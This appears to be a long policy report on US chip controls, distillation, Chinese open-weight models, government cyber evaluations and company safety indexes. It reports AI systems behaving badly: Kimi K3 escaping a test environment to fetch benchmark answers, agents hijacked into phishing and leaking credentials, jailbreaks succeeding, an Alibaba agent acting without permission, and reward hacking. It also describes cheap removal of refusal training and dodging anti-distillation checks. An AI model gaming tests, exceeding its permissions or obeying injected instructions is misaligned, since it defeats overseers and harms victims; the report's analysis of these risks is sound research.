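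The price of rivals' outputs limits how far distillation can replace compute. At $25 per million output tokens, the rate for Claude Opus 5, a billion tokens of answers cost $25,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab. Buying all 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's training text at that rate would cost $370 million, about 66 times the price of V3's official training run. Distillation is therefore a cheap way to improve an existing model, but it does not remove the need for pre-training. A lab that loses its rented chips cannot make up for them by copying more answers.

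### The accusations and the replies

According to Caijing, on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of developing its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and by training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get round the export controls. He called the distillation a covert form of technology theft. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* identifies the model Moonshot allegedly distilled as Anthropic's Fable.

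China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied the next day. He credited China's progress to technological self-reliance and international cooperation, and objected to turning trade and technology into political weapons. His reply, as quoted by Caijing, did not address the details of the charge. Separately, Bloomberg published documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes them, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*.

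OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with technical safeguards, which one of The Business Times' sources described as increasingly effective. A provider can find and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematically varied prompts, and can show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Such measures make distillation slower and more expensive but don't end it, because a determined customer can spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through resellers.

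The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence that training on American models' answers was valuable to Z.ai, since better safeguards against copying would otherwise have been unlikely to delay its flagship. But the claim that safeguards caused the delay comes from one unnamed person, and a model four times the size of Z.ai's previous one could be late for many reasons.

### Which abilities and refusals the student learns

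A student model learns from the teacher model's answers to prompts that the student's developer chose. If the prompts are mainly about programming and office tasks, the student improves mainly at those. The developer also can't train on answers the teacher refuses to give, such as an explanation of how to break into a computer.

The Decoder suggests that this happened with Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, though it is close to them on many general benchmarks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured skills that ordinary customers could hardly have copied from the filtered versions.

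The pattern is consistent with distillation but could have other causes. Exploiting software is difficult, and a model that is slightly weaker overall can do much worse on the hardest tasks. Moonshot may also have spent less on training for such tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored lower still, which could mean both companies copied American models or that Chinese models lag in this area for some other reason. A proper test would be to train identical student models on answers from the same teacher model, some with its filters on and others with them off, and then compare the students' skills.

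Training on a rival's outputs transfers refusals less reliably than abilities. A developer that wants a more capable model has little use for replies that decline to help and can delete them before training, which leaves the student with no examples of which requests the teacher refuses. Separate programs that filter the teacher's prompts and answers do not transfer at all. Kimi K3 agreed to help the government testers with attacks, which is consistent with this, though Moonshot could have added its own refusals afterwards regardless of what it had copied.

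The teacher's filters therefore give only partial protection. They keep the most dangerous answers out of the student's training data, but the student can still learn skills with dangerous uses from harmless answers. For example, a model that learns to find and fix bugs has learned part of what an attacker needs. Any dangerous ability the student gains comes without the teacher's safeguards. In the earlier sum, distillation can raise a developer's share of frontier work without bringing its r closer to the teacher's.

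### Slower, or out of the race?

Moonshot's forecast can mean two things. If each new model still comes as close to the frontier at release as before, doubling the interval between releases from six months to 12 makes Moonshot's best model three months older on average. If each new model instead brings only the improvement that six months of work used to bring, Moonshot progresses at half its former speed and falls another six months behind every year.

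A rough calculation supports the more pessimistic reading for a lab whose supply of chips stops growing. On the estimates used earlier for DeepSeek, effective compute at the frontier grows about twelvefold a year. A lab with a fixed number of chips has only the threefold growth that comes from better algorithms:

log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44

It would advance at 44% of the leader's pace and fall nearly seven months further behind each year. After a little over two years, it would still reach the level the leader had reached after one year.

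A single loss of compute does much less damage than a supply that stops growing. If rented chips do add 60% to what China owns, losing all of them would cut the country's total by about 38%. At twelvefold annual growth, that is a delay of a little over two months, and the delay would not increase as long as Chinese developers' remaining compute kept growing as fast as everyone else's. A lab that trains mainly abroad could lose most of its compute, while one with its own chips in China would lose hardly any.

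Restricted labs can also use Ascends, rent below the limit, or apply for the H200s that Washington now licenses, although China Money Network reports that American conditions have delayed shipments and that Beijing is reluctant to buy. Smuggling may matter more than any of these. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The November rule adds checks in five countries that smugglers might use, but it cannot affect chips already in China.

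On this evidence, closing the two routes will probably slow the leading Chinese labs but not remove them from the frontier in the next year. Over several years, the effect depends on how fast they can increase their supply of chips from other sources. A lab that falls seven months further behind each year would soon stop competing for the lead, but its models would still reach every level of danger that American models had reached earlier.

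The type of compute labs turn to also matters for safety. The owner of a rented data centre knows its customer, or can be made to find out, and can cut the customer off, but nobody outside China can cut off access to a smuggled chip. AsiaOne reports that fear of a crackdown led traders in China to stockpile restricted Nvidia chips before the rule came out. If labs replace rented compute with smuggled compute, Washington will have less influence over what they do with it.

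### Whether the labs respond by cutting safety work

The Business Times describes developers delaying models and economizing on computing. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5 and meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. MiniMax responded similarly to its own computing shortage.

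A chip shortage could either reduce safety work or allow more time for it. A lab that is months late with its flagship model may be tempted to skip weeks of testing. But when a lack of chips causes the delay, testers can use the time to prepare their tests and try them on unfinished versions while training continues.

GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model will show whether either lab does less testing or stops training its models to refuse requests under the new rule. Chinese developers that train mainly at home would provide a comparison, because the rule has little effect on them.

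## Why Chinese labs publish model weights, and what government tests found

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, so anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter them. One argument against chip controls is that they encourage labs to publish weights, because a lab that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers has a reason to give its model away and let others pay to run it. If that is right, the controls have made each model these labs develop riskier, because a published model reaches more people, with fewer safeguards, than one kept on its developer's servers.

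### How a shortage could favour publishing

A lab that keeps its weights private has to serve every request on chips it owns or rents. Suppose customers want 100 units of service and the lab's chips can supply 30. If the lab publishes the weights, cloud companies can supply the other 70, which the lab couldn't have sold anyway. A lab with chips for all 100 would risk losing up to 100 units of sales. A chip shortage therefore reduces the revenue a lab loses by publishing, but doesn't eliminate the loss, because competing hosts also push down the price of the 30 units it can supply.

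Some of the facts fit this explanation. DeepSeek blamed V4-Pro's high launch price on a lack of high-end compute, which suggests that demand exceeded what it could serve. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so mainly cloud companies and large firms bear the cost of running K3 elsewhere.

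Moonshot also wants a share of what those companies earn. It published K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Licence fees let a lab earn money from models run on other people's chips, which suits a lab with few chips of its own. They would equally suit a lab that wanted to build a large user base first and charge users later.

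Companies with plenty of compute have also published weights. OpenAI released those of gpt-oss, and Meta released those of Llama 3.1, which it trained on many more chip-hours than DeepSeek needed for V3. A lab overwhelmed by demand would gain most from publishing on the first day, but Moonshot offered K3 on its own service on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced a similar gap for the next model, with the service available in late October and the weights due by 4 November. The delay suggests that Moonshot wanted to make the first sales itself, though it may also have needed the time to prepare the files.

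### Adoption, state policy and the labs' own reasons

Chinese labs can win users from better-known American companies by publishing their model weights. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes the American bet on frontier models as losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive in performance. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The strategy does not always work. Moonshot kept publishing weights even though, by CAISI's count, its Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after its November 2025 release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

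Beijing has encouraged open models too. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and says state investment funds and subsidised compute help Chinese labs sustain heavy losses. The committee is campaigning against Chinese models, so its account of Chinese motives deserves some caution. But the official support is well documented and began years before the chip controls.

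That support may be weakening. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that analysts expected regulation to change as Chinese models approached the frontier and their security risks grew. In October Beijing proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover software flaws. Labs would presumably stop publishing their best models if the government told them to, however few chips they had.

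In October 2026, Moonshot defended open weights on security grounds, arguing that they help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). DeepSeek openly acknowledged a compute shortage when explaining its prices, although companies may not like to advertise one.

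Scarce compute therefore probably adds to the good reasons Chinese labs already have for publishing model weights. The evidence for this would be more direct if a lab stopped publishing weights once it had enough chips, or if a Chinese company with ample chips kept its best models closed while rivals with fewer chips published theirs.

### Which safeguards are lost

A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls. Every prompt passes through the developer's software, which can block the prompt, check the answer, keep a record and close the customer's account. This software is separate from the model, so the published weights don't include it. A company that hosts the published model can add its own filters, but nobody can make every user add them.

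Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, remains in published weights because it changes the parameters themselves. But anyone who has the weights can change them again. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such training as often easy to reverse. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

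| Safeguard | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users cannot alter it | Users can remove it |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Cover every request | Depend on whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer can spot and stop abuse | Developer cannot see private copies |
| Later fixes | Reach all users | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal | Developer can switch the model off | Impossible |
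| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Still does, unless a user retrains it |

In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Its weights were public by then, so Moonshot could improve the next model but could do nothing about the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

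Open weights also have benefits. UK AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires access to the weights.

Published models also make other companies' safeguards less useful. A filter on an American model achieves little if a blocked user can get similar help from a Chinese model without one. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) sees the growing popularity of these models as exposing the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

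### The tests of 2025

Most of the public evidence on how Chinese models behave in tests comes from the American and British governments. The American testing body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls and so has a stake in CAISI's findings.

When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

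DeepSeek did much worse on security. In a simulated workplace, agents built on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions from an outsider. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Even if the evaluators had political reasons to favour American models, differences this large are hard to explain by the choice of benchmarks.

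Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 40% of the problems on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the same as V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also found heavy censorship when it questioned the model in Chinese, but little in English. The published findings covered capability, censorship and adoption but included no tests of safeguards, so they don't show whether Moonshot was more careful than DeepSeek.

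### GLM-5.2's mixed results

The next evaluation was more favorable. Z.ai, a company on the U.S. Entity List, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general abilities and one from February 2026 in hacking.

CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system kept refining, though not as long as the closed American models. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with attacks, and known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

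In a separate test, GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 longer tasks that involved developing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) step by step. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models but considerably more than American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. In the security and safeguard tests, the American models had the same filters that the public gets, so CAISI was comparing an unfiltered model with filtered ones. This fairly represents what a criminal would encounter with each model, because the downloaded weights don't include any filters Z.ai may have. It is a less fair measure of how much effort each company put into training its model to refuse.

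An agency trying to disparage Chinese AI would probably not have published the results on hijacking. The results are also weak evidence against the idea that a chip shortage makes developers careless, because Z.ai faces tighter restrictions than most Chinese labs, yet its model resisted attack better than its Chinese rivals' models did. But without a similar test of Z.ai's earlier models, nobody can tell whether the company had improved.

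British testers reached similar conclusions about capability. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed as well as American models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it was nearly seven months behind. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had shrunk despite the chip controls. The safeguards of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro barely impeded the tests.

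### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can. The ExploitBench figure for American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

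| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

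UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exploit development or offensive operations. The American models were tested with their system-level safeguards switched off, so their scores measure the most the models can do and are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get from them. The practical gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the gap in scores, because an attacker could use all of K3's capabilities but would have had to get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters to use comparable abilities in their models.

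The evaluation was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier assessment, so a difference of a few points between models means little. However, Irregular, a private security company, found the same order. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long operations, although K3's research into new flaws did not lead to a confirmed attack.

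### Moonshot trims a model before release

Three months later, Moonshot removed security material and security tasks from the training of the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. The company had produced the model by giving K3 much more training, and noticed that it was becoming steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's explanation that some of this ability came from security material in the general training data and some from security tasks in the later stage of reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success.

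It then measured the effect of the removals on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. A version without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version for release solved 81.0%. The removals therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin reports that K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the removals reduced the improvement since K3 by about a sixth.

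According to AsiaOne, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, it said it did not want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle sets no fixed limit, because the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises soon after an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, whether or not anyone has fixed the vulnerable software by then.

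Without the removals, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model at hacking. The trimmed version ranks below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already available and which Moonshot scores at 85.7%. If Moonshot's figures are right, an attacker who could already use V4.1-Flash would gain little from the release of K3.1 Pro.

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because the weights were not yet available and all the scores came from a private test. Once the weights are published, anyone can measure what the released model can do and whether further training restores the missing skill. They cannot measure how much the skill was reduced unless Moonshot also shares the version without the reduction, which would defeat the purpose of reducing it.

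Even so, the case is some evidence against the claim that a shortage of compute makes labs drop precautions. Moonshot depended on rented and disputed chips, yet it worked to weaken its product in a way that customers would not welcome. It may have wanted to placate the US government, which had accused it of using banned chips, or the Chinese government, which had proposed export controls on hacking technology a week earlier. Moonshot must have planned the training before that proposal came out, though it could have known the proposal was coming. Either motive would suggest that governments can influence a lab's safety practice even when the lab is short of compute.

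### Evidence of misuse

Attackers use open models, and Chinese ones in particular. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine work and write malicious software. The groups may have been expanding anyway, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

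More detailed evidence comes from attacks using Artex, a free program that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and criminals were using it by August. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and a breach of one backup service exposed more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' copies of the program, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. The FBI attributes their popularity to capability, low cost and a lack of visible safeguards. The developer withdrew Artex in October, but copies continued to spread, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

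This is good evidence that cheap models with weak safeguards attract criminals, but weaker evidence that publishing the weights was to blame. Artex connects to outside model providers, so some of these attackers probably paid DeepSeek or another host for access without downloading the weights. A host could in principle have detected them and closed their accounts. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and run the same service with the same lack of filters, those attacks might have gone ahead unchanged.

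On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It linked the low cost of such attacks to the spread of programs like Artex "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models, so closed models contribute too. Artex also works with Claude and GPT models. Lawfare describes one hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

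The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. So far, AI seems to have helped attackers mainly to exploit old weaknesses that their victims had not fixed.

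### Weaker models in more hands

Whether a weaker open model is more dangerous than a stronger closed one depends on how much an attacker needs. For an attack that both models can manage, the main difference is how often each one helps. In CAISI's 2025 test of refusals, DeepSeek's model complied about 12 times as often as the American ones:

94% / 8% ≈ 12

By that crude measure, a closed model would add as much risk from the same number of attempts only if it were 12 times as useful each time it complied. Newer models will have different ratios, and determined attackers try more than once. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out account bans, which only the closed models' developers can impose.

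Cheaper models let attackers make more attempts. UK AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The Anthropic model got further, but an attacker searching thousands of small companies for weak security may prefer about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the same money. The popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models among Artex users suggests that many attackers make this choice.

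K3's lack of safeguards made no difference for attacks it could not carry out. It did not achieve full control with any of the 41 browser flaws, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. For attacks of that difficulty, the danger came from criminals who got around the American models' filters, stole their weights or bought access from a reseller.

That division does not last long. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Once a model with published weights has an ability, people can use it without safeguards from then on.

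For hacking, therefore, widely available weaker models probably add more risk today than stronger closed models, because most victims fall to attacks that the weaker models can already carry out. The stronger models are more dangerous to the hardest targets until open models catch up. These tests don't show whether the same is true for biological weapons or loss of control of an AI system. In those areas, a single success could matter more than thousands of ordinary break-ins, and the most capable model may be the main concern wherever it runs.

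The value of chip controls depends on how long open models take to match a dangerous ability after a closed model first shows it. Defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws during those months. Slowing Chinese labs gives defenders more time, even if the labs publish everything they make. That benefit could disappear if the chip shortage also led a lab to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed, because the release is permanent and the delay lasts only a few months. This is unlikely for Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, whose known motives gave them good reasons to publish with or without the controls.

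## Safety practices compared across companies

Government tests measure how a model behaves, but the composition effect depends more broadly on how carefully each developer works. The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas.

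The overall score is the average of the six area scores. An A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0, and a score below 0.7 is an F.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
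| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage of its text, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people.

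The three Chinese companies average 0.74, compared with 2.32 for the three leaders. Much of the difference comes from testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published tests of their models' abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI research, and of whether the models deceive people. The institute's researchers found no such tests in the documents for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai published a hacking score for GLM-5, but as a measure of the model's quality rather than its risk. Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release.

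### What the reviewers said

The reviewers found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research and a working system for handling incidents. Alibaba did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected and was relatively frank about its models' tendency to misbehave. They thought the company responded properly when one of its AI agents acted without permission.

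Neither company has published a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would be too dangerous and what the company would do about them. The reviewers attributed both grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They called leaving the most severe risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". DeepSeek drew the same criticism, and the institute listed no progress for the company.

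xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published a framework, but nothing in it links a crossed threshold to a decision about release. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its testing, which left out the ability to automate AI research. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images, including of children. Mistral, a French company, has no framework, did badly on safety benchmarks and has leaders who play down the risks of frontier AI.

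### A measure that depends on disclosure

The institute relies mainly on public documents, so it often cannot tell a company that does no testing from one that tests in private. It also cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights, since they rarely disclose this. The institute used a questionnaire to try to fill some of the gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer it.

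Answering the questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Two more concern schemes run by the G7 and the European Union, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. To limit bias against Chinese companies, the institute briefed reviewers on Chinese law, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

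A company's failure to publish safety test results is still some evidence of weak practice, because a company with reassuring results would have a commercial reason to publish them, especially if it wanted foreign customers. Private tests, however thorough, also give outsiders no way to check the company's judgement.

The index does not grade Moonshot, but a separate count by the research firm SemiAnalysis covers it and eight other Chinese developers. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

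This count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and the article includes no American figure for comparison. The count shows that publishing safety results is rare in China, but not how Moonshot compares with Z.ai or whether the practice is becoming more common.

### Changes since the winter

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the winter edition, used evidence up to 8 November 2025. It did not cover Mistral.

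| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

All three Chinese companies scored lower in the summer, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their practices got worse. In risk assessment, Z.ai fell from D+ to F and Alibaba from D to F. Neither company had published a safety framework by either edition, and the reviewers do not say that either dropped tests it used to run. The reviewers may have expected more as models became more capable. Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left the panel, one new reviewer had joined, and the institute had added two indicators to the area of current harms.

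In that area, which relies most on how models behave, Z.ai rose from D to C- and Alibaba from D+ to C-, while DeepSeek fell from D+ to D-. The most likely explanation is that Z.ai's and Alibaba's models became somewhat safer to use while the companies continued to publish very little about severe risks. DeepSeek's decline is harder to discount because it fell in both respects.

### What Chinese law requires

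Chinese developers lack company frameworks, but they face binding national rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, these rules require companies to file details of their algorithms with regulators and carry out a security assessment before launching a service. Companies must also label AI-generated content, keep records of where training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. The penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and loss of licences, while a company that breaks its own voluntary framework faces no comparable penalty.

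The details are in technical standards that are formally voluntary. But regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, so companies have little choice about following them.

These rules deal mainly with content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes regulators as most concerned with keeping AI output within state content rules and away from politically sensitive topics. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A model can pass an assessment under these rules without anyone testing whether it could help make a biological weapon.

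As of June 2026, China had no binding national rule that specifically addressed frontier risks or set out how companies should assess them. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, but the article creates no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". California, by contrast, now requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

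Official guidance goes further than the law. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards. The framework calls for developers to test regularly for a potential loss of control and warns about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A third version followed in September 2026. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), it warns that AI development may show a "self-accelerating trend".

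A draft standard in Shanghai lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the abilities that could make a model dangerous, but it requires testing only for cyberattacks. China's main AI standards body has also set up a safety group, and a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China.

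The Chinese government can impose firm rules when it chooses to. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a binding ban on offering minors virtual partners or family members. But the government has so far left the most severe risks to guidance and standards.

### Whether regulation replaces company frameworks

The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because they expect the government to set the rules. On this view, the lack of a safety framework is less worrying at Alibaba than at an American company, because Chinese regulation already covers some of what a framework would.

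The grades support this view for current harms, which Chinese law covers best. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, only a notch below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta and xAI. But DeepSeek, under the same law, got a D-. The argument is much weaker for dangerous abilities, because a company framework for them would not duplicate any binding rule. A regulator may receive test results in private, but the available evidence doesn't show that companies have to produce them.

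China also has institutions that could do such testing. Graylin and colleagues describe a network of state-backed laboratories, universities and standards bodies, of which the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps has the strongest technical skills. They found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to companies' models before release. It also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors.

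At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries voluntarily pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. None of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments within China.

### What Chinese developers publish about severe risks

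Chinese research on these risks has grown quickly. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database that listed 50–60 new Chinese safety papers each month by mid-2026, up from about two in 2023. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have also published a detailed framework for frontier risks and test results.

The later technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports mixed results for several safety measures. One method reduced a model's measured ability to shift people's opinions by up to 62%. Removing flawed examples from training data made models only slightly more honest. Reminding AI agents to behave safely gave only "superficial protection" against problems such as reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing the task properly.

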